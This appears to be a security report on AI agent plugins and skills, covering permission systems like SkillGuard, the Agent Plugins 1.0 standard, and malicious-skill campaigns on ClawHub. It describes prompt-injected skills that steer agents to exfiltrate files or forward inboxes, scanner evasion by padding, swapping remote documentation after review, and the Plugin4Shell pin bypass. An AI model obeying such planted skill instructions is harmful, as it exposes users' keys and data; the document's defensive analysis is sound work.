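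Of 50 flaws in core extensions, 44 involved scripts or data fetched over an unencrypted connection, which the design had not blocked and where someone on the same network could change them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that banning unencrypted scripts, along with code embedded in a page's HTML, would have prevented 47 of the 50. They wanted the bans to be compulsory because 31 extensions had flaws that their developers could have avoided with two simple, optional precautions. Chrome later imposed a compulsory policy on extensions that used its newer features, partly because of this study.

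Carlini and colleagues excluded malicious extensions because they thought these required other defences, such as warnings and scans of the store. Chrome's later Manifest V3 rules, which Google announced in 2020, were aimed partly at such extensions. They forbid extensions to include third-party code from outside their own package and replace several powerful functions with narrower ones.

Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) tested these rules in *Manifest V3 Unveiled* by automatically converting 517 known malicious extensions from the old format to the new one. The new rules removed 87.8 per cent of the functions that the researchers linked to malicious or vulnerable code, but 154 of the converted extensions (29.8 per cent) still worked and tried to contact addresses known to be malicious. When the researchers added a manifest declaration that makes some of an extension's files available to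 web pages, the extensions could bring in outside code again, and 290 of them (56 per cent) worked.

These numbers are rough. Some extensions may have failed only because the converter handled them badly, which an attacker would repair by hand. Also, contacting a malicious address doesn't prove that an extension could still steal anything. The evidence that attackers can adapt is clearer, since a small change to the manifest almost doubled the number of extensions that worked. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025), a study of fake AI tools for the browser, found that real attackers have adapted by misusing the functions and settings that Manifest V3 still offers. It recommends examining an extension's manifest and code and also watching it run, because none of these is enough alone.

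### What carries over to agents

Plugin authors for AI agents will probably make the same mistakes as the Android developers, so they need documentation that shows which permission each function requires. Chrome's experience suggests that an enforced list of permissions can limit the damage from a careless author's mistake, and that compulsory rules work better than advice. It also suggests that hostile authors will study the rules and use whatever they still allow.

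But Chrome could enforce its permission lists because Google had built it so that extensions must go through the browser to reach files, browsing history and other websites. An agent that loads native plugins into its own process is closer to the old Firefox. Adding a permission list without sandboxing the plugins would give users more information but no more protection. Chrome and Android also each had one company that defined the permissions. Agents don't yet share a set of permissions, and Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves them to each agent.

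Skills fit the older permission system least well. A phone app needs permission because its own code opens the camera, but a skill without scripts acts only through the language model, so a permission list for its own code would be empty. To limit such a skill, the core has to trace the model's actions back to the skill that prompted them.

### Permissions for skills

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that gives permissions to the skill itself. It distinguishes the context plane, where a skill brings instructions and documents into the model's input, from the action plane, where a skill causes the agent to open files, run commands or contact other services.

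SkillGuard requires each skill to have a manifest that lists its permissions, such as `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB`. The skill's author can mark each permission as allowed, denied or requiring user confirmation, and can restrict it further, for example to the current working folder. Permissions also cover loading outside content into the model's input and passing work to other agents, skills or MCP servers. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the skill's permissions to the policy for that session. Before each tool call, a hook translates the tool's name into a permission and checks it against the policy.

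Shell commands are harder to check because one command can do many things. A small separate agent reads the command and any scripts it refers to, then works out which permissions they require. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. In one test, an attacker had added a step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step told the agent to run `file_backup.py`, which actually sent the document to the attacker's server. The skill's manifest didn't declare `POST_WEB`, so SkillGuard stopped the script.

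Pan and colleagues ran 50 skills from SkillInject on three agents, with and without SkillGuard. SkillInject is a public collection that contains a safe version of each skill and versions with a hidden attack. Some attacks look like a plausible step in the task, while others are obvious. A separate language model judged the outcomes. The researchers measured how often the agent completed its legitimate task during the plausible attacks.

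| Agent and model | Plausible attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

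SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but its effect varied widely between agents. Codex gained the most protection, but the number of tasks it completed fell from 40 to 32 of 41. Gemini still carried out more than half of the plausible attacks. Claude Code resisted nearly all of them without SkillGuard, and its drop from two successful attacks to one is too small to show that SkillGuard helped. These are small models, so a stronger model might have a different attack success rate before SkillGuard is added.

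SkillGuard also used 24.7 per cent more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Codex's average run time rose from 190 to 365 seconds, partly because it made a new plan each time SkillGuard refused something. Claude Code became faster because it tended to stop after a refusal.

The attacks that got through show how coarse the permissions are. One altered email skill contained an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The skill needs permission to send email for its normal work, so SkillGuard allowed the attack. Another attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document, which required only the permissions that any editing task needs. Pan and colleagues suggest listing the permitted web addresses as well. That would stop a script from contacting an unknown server, but it wouldn't help when the attacker uses the permitted email service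 or changes a document's text.

This also limits SkillGuard's control over the context plane. It can check whether a skill may load outside text, but once that text is in the model's input, the permission doesn't control the instructions it contains. The tests counted successful attacks overall and didn't measure this part separately.

The test used unusually good manifests. Two researchers wrote one for each skill after reading its safe version and before the attacks. This resembles somebody hijacking an honest author's skill without changing the manifest. A hostile author would write the manifest too, and could declare `POST_WEB` for a "backup" feature. The results don't show how SkillGuard would handle that, and much would depend on whether the user or a reviewer questioned the permission.

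Pan and colleagues also checked their permissions against 1,260 real skills from SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. Of these, 784 told the agent to act on a particular kind of resource, such as a file or a web page, and all but one of the 1,408 resources fitted a category on their list. The list is therefore broad enough to describe what skills do. But broad categories make that easier, and the email attack succeeded because a category was too broad.

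SkillGuard decides whether to allow a command before the command starts. If its small agent misreads a script and allows it, the script runs with whatever rights the agent's tools have, unless a sandbox also limits it. SkillGuard also checks each action against one policy for the whole session. That policy includes the permissions of every loaded skill, so the weather skill might be able to use a permission that only the email skill declared.

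### Approval prompts

When a permission list doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, the system usually asks the user. SkillGuard lets the user allow the action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Approval for the session keeps the original restrictions, so approving a write to the working folder doesn't let the skill write elsewhere.

Permission prompts work only if people read them. An agent may need dozens of commands for an ordinary programming task, and nearly all are harmless, so reading each prompt carefully takes time and rarely changes the answer. According to OpenClaw's developers, users soon switch on "YOLO mode", which stops the prompts, so that work can continue. In 2011, Felt and colleagues similarly warned that unnecessary Android permissions teach users to accept dangerous ones casually.

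OpenClaw's developers give no figures for how often users approve prompts or turn them off. The IsolateGPT and SkillGuard tests don't provide any either, because neither showed its prompts to real users. In the SkillGuard test, Pan and colleagues automatically approved every request for a declared permission. They argue that real users would refuse some of these requests, so SkillGuard should do better in practice. This is true if SkillGuard always blocks undeclared actions. But as they describe it, SkillGuard also lets the user decide about undeclared actions, and a tired user might approve an attack that the test blocked.

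A prompt also has to describe the action correctly. Suppose that an operator lets the agent run `bash`, the program that interprets shell commands, but not `rm`, which deletes files. The agent then requests this command:

```bash
bash -c "rm -rf ~/saved-forecasts"
```

A check that looks only at the first word finds `bash` and lets the command through. OpenClaw now examines the text inside common wrappers like this, so a forbidden program is still forbidden when `bash` starts it. When OpenClaw asks for approval, it also highlights the programs inside the wrapper, using Tree-sitter, a tool that breaks code into its grammatical parts. This lets the user see `rm` even in a command that starts `bash`, which starts Python. The check doesn't let through forms of PowerShell, the Windows command language, that OpenClaw can't parse.

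Inspecting a command still doesn't reveal everything it will do. A command that runs a script may contain only the script's filename, and some harmless-looking programs can start others, as `find` can with `-exec`. Native plugins can avoid the prompts entirely.

OpenClaw's developers consider parsing easier than deciding when to ask for approval, because a fixed list doesn't account for the user's current task. Deleting `~/saved-forecasts` is sensible if the user asked the agent to clear out old forecasts, but suspicious if the user asked whether it will rain tomorrow. The developers are therefore experimenting with contextual approval, which takes the task into account. The agent would ask less often, so a prompt would be a sign that something unusual was happening. Contextual approval could also catch the email attack that SkillGuard missed, since forwarding the whole inbox uses a declared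 permission but has nothing to do with what the user wanted.

However, a person or a program has to judge what the user wanted. For users of OpenAI's models, OpenClaw offers Auto Review, a Codex feature in which a separate reviewer agent replaces the user's manual approval when an action would go beyond the sandbox. The reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge the task, and hostile text that misled the first model might also mislead the reviewer if both read it. Its decisions are harder to examine in advance than a list of permitted files. OpenClaw's developers report no test of either approach. An operator who tries one could also enforce a permission list, so that a wrong approval can't give a plugin more access than the list allows.

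## What does the Agent Plugins 1.0 standard guarantee?

Agent Plugins 1.0 makes it easy to publish a plugin that works in several agents, but such a plugin depends on each agent to enforce its permission list. The standard specifies how the package is laid out on disk and forbids "clients", its term for agents that load plugins, from doing a few dangerous things with the package. It does not define any permissions.

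### Who governs it and who supports it

According to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*, Vercel, a web hosting company, started the proposal and refined it with Amazon, GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor editor. They published version 1.0.0 on 6 August 2026. A steering committee from these companies governs the standard, and Google joined the maintainers on the day of publication. Kirschner, who sits on the committee, points out that the project is independent of the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP. Anyone can publicly propose a change, but the maintainers want evidence that several clients need it and will implement it the same way.

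VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Amazon's Kiro supported the format at launch. By 20 August, Agent Plugins' *Compatible Clients* also listed OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, Grok Bot and NanoClaw. The list shows whether each client loads skills and which kinds of MCP connection it supports. It doesn't show whether the client follows the standard's security rules, but the project publishes a checklist of those rules that developers can use to check their own clients.

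Claude Code is not on the list, although Anthropic created both MCP and the skills format. Claude Code kept its own plugin format when the standard came out. Blake Crosley, a developer who writes guides to coding agents, wrote in his commentary *Agent Plugins 1.0* that he found no public explanation for Anthropic's absence. Codex can import Claude Code plugins, but Crosley found no way for Claude Code to import Codex plugins. The skills inside a plugin work in both because both use the same folder format.

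### A minimal plugin

The weather plugin could look like this as an Agent Plugin:

```
weather/
├── plugin.json
├── mcp.json
├── bin/
│   └── forecast
├── skills/
│   └── plan-a-trip/
│       └── SKILL.md
└── com.github.copilot/
    └── hooks/
```

Its manifest, `plugin.json`, needs only two fields:

```json
{
  "$schema": "<identifier of the 1.0.0 manifest schema>",
  "name": "weather"
}
```

The `$schema` field identifies the version of the standard that the plugin follows. A client that doesn't support that version must reject the plugin. Every client must use the rules it already has and not download a schema while loading a plugin, so nobody can change how a client checks plugins by tampering with a schema on a website.

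Eight optional fields hold details such as the version, author and licence. Clients must report and ignore any other top-level field. The previous section's weather manifest, which listed `permissions`, would therefore load in a conforming client, but the list would have no effect. The plugin's author could move the list into the optional `extensions` field, under the name of one client. That client might then read it, and all the others would skip it.

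Clients look for skills in the immediate subfolders of `skills/` and for MCP servers in `mcp.json`, and the manifest can't point them anywhere else. Because these locations are fixed, a reviewer knows where to find everything that all clients will load. Claude Code's format is looser, since its manifest can contain paths for components such as commands and hooks, according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*.

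The file `mcp.json` describes the server:

```json
{
  "$schema": "<identifier of the 1.0.0 MCP schema>",
  "mcpServers": {
    "forecast": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "./bin/forecast",
      "args": ["--cache", "${PLUGIN_DATA}/forecasts"]
    }
  }
}
```

With `stdio`, the client starts a local program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. With the other two types, the client connects to a remote server over the web. Before the standard, some clients had to infer the type from the structure of the settings.

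The client replaces `${PLUGIN_DATA}` with the path of a folder that it creates for the plugin and keeps when the plugin updates, and `${PLUGIN_ROOT}` with the path of the plugin's own folder. It makes these replacements in a local server's arguments, environment values and working directory, and must not expand any other variable.

Each client can have a folder for features outside the standard, named after a web domain its maker controls. Other clients ignore that folder. GitHub Copilot's folder is `com.github.copilot`.

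### Rules with a security effect

Most of the requirements, including the fixed folders, the explicit connection types and the two placeholders, exist so that a package loads the same way everywhere. A smaller group also protects the user.

| Rule | What it prevents | What a hostile plugin can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Files from the package must lie inside the plugin's folder, even after the client follows links | The client reads or runs a file elsewhere on the computer for the plugin | Open the file from its own program |
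| `command` is one program, never a line for a shell to interpret | Extra text in the setting becomes a second command | Start other programs once it is running |
| Clients expand no variables in web addresses or headers | The client sends the user's keys to the plugin author's server | Read keys from its own environment, if the client passes them on |
| Remote servers need HTTPS | Someone on the network reads or changes the traffic | Keep whatever the client sends |
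| Clients don't pass on a package's headers to another site unless the user agrees | A redirect exposes the headers to a stranger | Send data elsewhere from its own server |

The weather plugin's author could add a link called `notes.md` to the skill's folder that leads to the user's login key, `~/.ssh/id_rsa`. If a client opened the link when the model tried to read the notes, the key would end up in the model's input. Under the first rule, a conforming client works out where the link leads and refuses to open it.

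But the author could write `bin/forecast` so that it opens the key itself. The client would still start this program, because the file lies inside the package. The Agent Plugins specification states that its path rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess". The rules restrict what the client does on the plugin's behalf, but the client still determines how large *R* is in the containment test, where *R* is everything the plugin's own code can reach. MCP doesn't require isolation either.

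The rule about `command` matches the advice Pillar Security gave after the OpenCode flaw, but it would not have prevented that flaw, which arose during sign-in. Agent Plugins leaves sign-in to the client.

The `command` can also be the bare name of a program that is already on the computer. One of the specification's examples uses `npx`, which can download a package from npm and run it. Someone who reads every file in such a plugin may not see the code that will run.

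Clients may also differ in which program they start when a command is a bare name such as `node`. A plugin can set `PATH`, the list of folders where the system looks for programs, and each client decides whether to use that setting to find the command. If a package contains its own program called `node` and puts that program's folder first in `PATH`, one conforming client might start the real Node and another the packaged program. The name gives the packaged program no extra rights, but it could mislead a reviewer or a company that approves servers by command.

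The data folder also carries a risk. Agent Plugins suggests that plugins use it for installed libraries and generated code, and clients must preserve it across updates. A hijacked release could leave altered code in the folder, and the next, clean release might run it. A user who learns of such an attack should delete the folder as well as update the plugin.

One portability rule makes isolation easier. A conforming plugin must not depend on environment variables that the client happens to pass on, except those that help the system find a program. A client can therefore start the weather server in a nearly empty environment, without the model provider's key, and a conforming plugin should still work. The standard has no such rule for files. A plugin can rely on reading the user's whole home directory and still conform, so a client that strictly limits file access may break some plugins.

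### When part of a plugin fails

A serious error in `plugin.json`, such as a missing name, makes the client reject the whole plugin. Other failures affect only part of it. If `mcp.json` is invalid or follows a different version of the standard, the client turns off the plugin's servers but still loads its skills. The client skips a malformed skill or server, and it continues if a server won't start. Agent Plugins recommends that clients report such failures but in most cases does not require it.

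This keeps a useful plugin working when one server is down, but it can also separate a risky component from the one meant to control it. A company might give its deployment assistant a skill for releasing software and a Copilot hook that blocks releases outside working hours. Copilot would load both, but Cursor has to ignore Copilot's folder, so it would load the skill without the hook. The standard doesn't treat this as an error or require the client to report it. The company would do better to put the check inside the MCP server that carries out the release, because the release couldn't then happen without it.

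### What each client decides

Developers of clients make nearly all the decisions that determine how much harm a plugin can do.

| Left to the client | How clients handle it |
|---|---|
| Isolation | NanoClaw runs each agent in a container, while OpenClaw runs on the user's machine |
| Installation and updates | Copilot offers a marketplace by default; Codex searches local, personal, workspace and remote catalogues |
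| Permissions and company policy | GitHub's business customers can block plugins and limit developers to approved marketplaces |
| Sign-in | Each client runs the sign-in and stores the credentials |
| Trust in the publisher | Each client or marketplace sets its own rules on identity and signatures |
| Hooks, commands and custom agents | Copilot loads them from its own folder; other clients ignore that folder |

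The manifest's `version` field is optional and can contain any text the author chooses. Clients may use it to check for updates, but it can't pin a plugin to reviewed code, because an attacker can change the files without changing the version.

In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) defend these omissions, arguing that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different duties to their users, so one permission model would not suit them all. Kirschner adds that hooks, commands and similar features do not yet have consistent meanings or security models across clients. A hook written for one agent might run at a different time in another, or with different permissions.

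These are good reasons for leaving out hooks, but weaker ones for leaving out permissions. The standard could have included a common format for listing the folders and addresses a plugin needs, and still let each client decide what to do with the list. Without that format, an author who wants to declare the weather plugin's needs must write a separate list for each client that reads one.

### What Context7 and Magpie gained

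Context7, a service from Upstash, gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for programming libraries. Before the standard, Upstash maintained separate plugins for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Copilot, and their features had diverged. The Claude Code plugin had a command for looking up documentation and a helper agent for research. The Cursor plugin had a rule that was always active, and the Codex plugin contained only skills.

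Upstash has published an Agent Plugin with the parts that work everywhere, which are the skills and the connection to its server. Any compatible client can load it, including clients for which Upstash had never written a plugin. The command, the helper agent and the rule can't go into the portable part, so the four older plugins remain in the company's repository.

The portable plugin also had to drop a login method. Some of the older plugins contained a header with the placeholder `${CONTEXT7_API_KEY}`, which the client replaced with the user's key when it connected. According to Upstash's *Agent Plugins Explained*, the new standard rules this out because clients don't expand variables in headers and a package must not contain a real key. Users therefore sign in through OAuth, in which they approve access on the service's website and the client receives a token.

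The restriction is inconvenient for Upstash, but it prevents a simple kind of theft. If clients filled in any variable, a hostile weather plugin could reference the variable holding the model provider's key in a header addressed to its author's server, and the client would send the key. However, more plugins now rely on each client's sign-in code, and OpenCode got its own wrong.

Apache Magpie, a collection of agent skills, needed fewer changes. Its skills were already in the right folders, so its developers only had to add a `plugin.json`. They still ship client-specific manifests next to it, because in August 2026 no single manifest worked in every client. The installation steps also differ between agents, and the developers warn that the commands and catalogues are still changing.

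If a package contains both a portable manifest and client-specific ones, a reviewer has to read both kinds. Even when the portable manifest is accurate, a client-specific one can make its client load a hook that the reviewer never opened.

### Does a shared format make plugins safer?

One argument in favour of the standard is that a single tool can check every plugin. In an early example, some plugins in Awesome Copilot, a marketplace for GitHub Copilot users, named their MCP servers through a private entry in `extensions`. The marketplace removed that entry from the manifests it served, so the servers went missing. Awesome Copilot's *AGENTS.md* and the accompanying change show that the maintainers moved the settings to the standard `mcp.json` and began to check that file against the published schema.

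This shows that a shared format can catch broken packages. It isn't evidence about attacks, because a plugin that steals keys can have a valid `mcp.json`. A shared format may also help people build scanners for malicious code, but the scanners would still have to recognise that code.

The standard could also reduce the number of loaders that clients need to write themselves, and so prevent mistakes like OpenClaw's with the package called `@malicious/..`. It allows only lowercase letters, digits, hyphens and single periods in names, so a client that checked the name before using it for a folder would have rejected that one. So far, though, the number of loaders has probably risen. Copilot supports the new format, and GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* promises continued support for older plugins with no need to migrate. Clients will need fewer loaders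 only if they retire their old formats.

Crosley argues that a portable package without a way to verify its origin also makes attacks portable, since one poisoned plugin now installs in many clients. In August, *Um padrão para todos os agentes de IA*, from the Portuguese technology site Pplware, reported the same concern among engineers. Neither gives an example of a malicious Agent Plugin that spread this way, so the concern remains hypothetical.

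Crosley's strongest evidence is ElasticBack, an August 2026 study in which researchers planted a backdoor in a single skill document. It shows that a plugin's contents can be dangerous, but skills and MCP servers were portable before the standard existed. An attacker who wanted to reach five agents then had to write five small wrappers, which took little effort.

Still, the format suits attackers rather well. An attacker needs only a skill that misleads the model or a server that reads files, and both are portable between clients. Upstash also needs commands, rules and helper agents to give its users a good experience in each client, and those aren't portable. The package can deliver a skill and a server together, so one installation can provide both the misleading instructions and the program that acts on them.

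How far an attack spreads will depend more on marketplaces and company controls than on the plugin format. GitHub's managed settings can block a plugin in VS Code and in Copilot's command-line tool, app and cloud agent. They don't cover Cursor or Codex, so a company that blocks a malicious plugin through GitHub must also block it in any other agent its developers use.

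## Can review, signing and version pinning stop a malicious plugin?

A marketplace can review a plugin before listing it, using a scanner, a human reader or both. The publisher can sign each release so that anyone can check who published it. The marketplace or the user can pin the plugin to one version so that a later release doesn't replace the reviewed code.

Review, signing and version pinning all act before the code runs. Suppose a marketplace has scanned the weather plugin, its author has signed it and the user has pinned its version. If OpenClaw loads it as a native plugin, the code can still open the file that holds the user's keys, so *R* in the containment test is unchanged. The controls only reduce the chance that code with this access is malicious, which still matters a great deal for agents that run plugins without a sandbox.

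| Control | What it establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | The files don't resemble known bad code | New or disguised code, and code that the plugin fetches later |
| Human review | A person found nothing wrong in the version they read | A harmful line that looks routine |
| Signing | Who published the release | A hostile author's own release, or one from a hijacked account |
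| Pinning | Which version the user runs | A version that was already malicious |

### The ClawHub campaign

In early 2026 Koi, which sells tools for checking extensions, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with his own OpenClaw agent and validated each finding. He attributed 335 of the malicious skills to what appeared to be a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

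Most of these skills used the same trick. A skill offered to track a cryptocurrency wallet or summarise YouTube videos, and its professional-looking documentation told the user to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal, and the command downloaded a program that Koi identified as Atomic Stealer. Criminals rent Atomic Stealer for 500 to 1,000 dollars a month to steal passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. Another 29 skills in the campaign had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.

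Two of the other six skills searched a prediction market as advertised, but one line among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. Another skill, `rankaj`, posed as a weather tool but read a file of settings and secrets in the agent's own folder and sent the contents to an outside address.

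Later counts were higher, partly because the marketplace was growing. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, counted 472. The Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184, according to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*. The firms searched at different times and used their own criteria, so their totals aren't directly comparable. The totals also count skills, not installations, and a skill that nobody installed did no harm.

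ClawHub may have had an unusually high share of malicious skills in its first months. By May 2026 the security company ESET had analysed nearly 900,000 skills and classed just over 3,000 of them, about 0.3 per cent, as malicious (Help Net Security, *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware*, 2026). It classed another 25,000 or so as suspicious. Those skills can, for example, run commands or load credentials, which many legitimate skills also need to do.

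### ClawHub's response

ClawHub began sending new skills to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines. It also added its own scanner, ClawScan, alongside checks of each release's metadata and origin, and human moderators. In May 2026, OpenClaw described how ClawHub attaches the result to a specific release, which it can mark as clean, suspicious, held, quarantined, revoked or malicious. If an attacker hijacks a plugin, the earlier version's verdict therefore doesn't apply to the malicious update.

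ClawHub can block downloads of releases that it has marked as malicious or quarantined, which keeps the code off the user's machine. OpenClaw's developers showed their installer refusing such a release. But the block applies only to ClawHub, so users can still install plugins from GitHub, a private registry or a file that somebody sends them. The developers hoped to extend scanning to these plugins but hadn't decided how.

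The scanners also flag many honest skills. In April 2026, OpenClaw reported that its team had closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub in a month. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious. These figures don't give the scanner's error rate, because they leave out the skills it judged correctly and the authors who never appealed.

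Even a fairly accurate scanner produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. With ESET's proportions, a scanner that catches 90 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones would find 2,700 of the 3,000 malicious skills but also flag about 17,900 of the 897,000 harmless ones. Only about 13 per cent of its warnings would be correct. If the marketplace blocked everything the scanner flagged, it would mostly block honest authors. If it only showed warnings, users would learn to ignore them, as OpenClaw's developers point out.

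Scanners also miss attacks. Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were already in use, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two were presented as assistants for financial traders and contained almost the same prerequisites section as the ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other.

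Another of the five, `omnicogg`, hid its attack by putting the malicious command at the start of a documentation file and adding 22 megabytes of padding after it. Many scanners skip files above a certain size, and VirusTotal returned a clean result. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) reports that disguise works against scanners in general. It describes a university experiment that repackaged 1,613 malicious skills and got them past every scanner more than 90 per cent of the time.

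The last two skills contained no ordinary malware. One got users' agents to pool cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled, in a scheme to push up the price of a new token. The other gave financial advice but recommended products through links that earned its author a commission. A scanner that looks for stolen passwords or hidden downloads is unlikely to flag either, since the harm comes from what the skill tells the agent to do.

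OpenClaw's maintainers deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. Unit 42's study shows that some attacks got through but not what proportion, since it doesn't report how many malicious skills the scanners stopped. Unit 42's parent company sells security products, including Koi's.

### Skills that change after review

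A reviewer can read every word of a skill and still miss an attack if the skill depends on something outside its folder. The skill that gave financial advice, `money-radar`, fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website before answering any question. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing that list. A new scan would have found the same files, and pinning the skill's version would not have frozen the list.

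The security firm AIR demonstrated a more dangerous version in June 2026. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares the firm's report with the traces the experiment left on GitHub. AIR wrote a competent skill for designing landing pages with Stitch, a real Google product. The skill instructed the agent to consult Stitch's online documentation, treat it as authoritative, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. A careful author might give the same instructions for any new SDK.

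But AIR, not Google, owned the documentation's address. The researchers could wait until a marketplace had accepted the skill, then replace the page with instructions of their own. The skill's text contained nothing malicious for a scanner to find, and a human reviewer would have needed to know Google's real address to notice the problem. Hoppe found that the file was still in a public plugin collection on GitHub in September.

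AIR reported that the skill had reached more than 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) advised scepticism about this number because it comes only from AIR, which was launching its own managed marketplace. Whatever the true number, anyone can check the method by reading the skill and seeing where it sends the agent.

The Hacker News recommends checking a skill's files and whatever they point to, and checking again after any change. This helps, but the owner of a web page can edit it after each check. An author can avoid most of the problem by including the documentation in the skill's folder instead of linking to it, where a reviewer can read it and a pin covers it. This doesn't work for a remote MCP server, because its owner can change what it returns at any time, as Red Hat notes.

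### What a signature proves

Traditionally, a publisher signs a release with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved these exact files. If an attacker steals the key, their releases look just as genuine.

Red Hat, which sells signing software to companies, recommends a newer method used in Sigstore, an open-source signing system that began at Red Hat. The publisher proves their identity when signing and receives a short-lived certificate, and Sigstore records each signature in a public log. The package registries npm and PyPI also let a project publish directly from one named repository and build process, so there is no long-lived password to steal. Both registries support provenance records, which identify the source code and build process that produced a package.

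These records can expose certain attacks on the weather plugin. A fake release uploaded from another computer won't have a record linking it to the real repository, so a client that requires this record can refuse to install it. After an attack, investigators can also use the log to see which releases came from a compromised account.

A signature doesn't show that the code is safe. The attackers behind the ClawHavoc skills could have signed every one of them in their own names. If an attacker gains control of the real weather plugin's repository and publishes a malicious version through the usual build process, the signature and the provenance record will both be accurate. Red Hat therefore advises maintainers to protect the repository. A second person should approve every change, even those by senior developers, so that an attacker who takes over one account can't publish alone.

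A signature also helps only if somebody checks who made it. The copy of Atomic Stealer that Koi examined had only an "ad hoc" signature, which isn't backed by a certificate from Apple's developer programme. Such a signature can show whether the file has changed since signing, but not who signed it.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning failed in four major coding agents in 2026 because the agents didn't check which version they had received. Developers usually keep plugins in Git, which stores every saved version of a project. Each saved version, called a commit, has an identifier that Git calculates from its contents. A marketplace can pin a plugin by listing the identifier of the commit it approved. Changing any character of the code changes the identifier, so a pin should always lead to the same files.

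Let *c* be the pinned identifier and id(*x*) the identifier of the code *x* that the agent actually received. The agent should load *x* only if

id(*x*) = *c*.

The four agents requested *c* but never made this comparison. This was usually harmless because Git returned the right commit. But something else in a repository, such as a branch, can have the same name as a commit's identifier. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this to deliver different code while the pin still looked correct.

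AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working attacks on all four agents and told their makers in June. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, they could fetch the attacker's code without the user doing anything.

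| Agent | Maker's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix when AIR published its findings |
| Gemini CLI | Google has deprecated the program and won't fix it; it recommends its newer agent, Antigravity |

GitHub objected that its platform already refuses branch and tag names that imitate commit identifiers, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. This protects Copilot users whose plugins come from GitHub. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which allow such names. GitHub's rule makes the attack less likely, but a check inside the agent works wherever the code comes from.

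The two fixes support AIR's claim that the flaw was real, but the firm's advertising deserves more caution. AIR's researchers wrote that customers of its own marketplace and filtering product were never affected. They also argued that no marketplace can guarantee protection by itself, because the missing check belongs in the agent.

An agent that compares the identifiers still runs whatever the marketplace approved. In the weather example, a correct pin protects the user if the attacker takes over the author's account after the review, but not if the reviewed version was already malicious or the marketplace moves its pin to the attacker's release without reading it.

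### Hijacked skills

AIR's other research suggests that attackers often get the control that Plugin4Shell requires. In its SkillJacking work, the firm found 925 skills in active use that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, and it estimated that they reached 134,000 agents. AIR sells protection against this kind of attack, and neither number has independent confirmation. The numbers also don't show how many of the skills delivered malicious code.

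Zenity Labs, a separate security research team, found a similar danger on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry. Attackers published harmless copies of existing skills, then added code that stole credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. That count can include repeat and automated installations, so the number of victims may be much smaller. Zenity's findings confirm that a clean first version is a poor guide to later ones, but they don't confirm AIR's count, because these attackers copied skills instead of taking over the originals.

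Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills that Zenity reported, but users still had to delete the copies already on their machines. A marketplace can withdraw a plugin in minutes, but that doesn't remove it from the folder where the agent loads it. A company that hears about a hijacked plugin therefore has to block new downloads and find every installed copy.

### One pinned server, fifteen sets of dependencies

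A correct pin may cover only part of the code that runs. In November 2026, James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, described an MCP server on an administrator's workstation. Its settings pinned one release and never changed, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version, including the encryption and login-token libraries and the MCP SDK itself.

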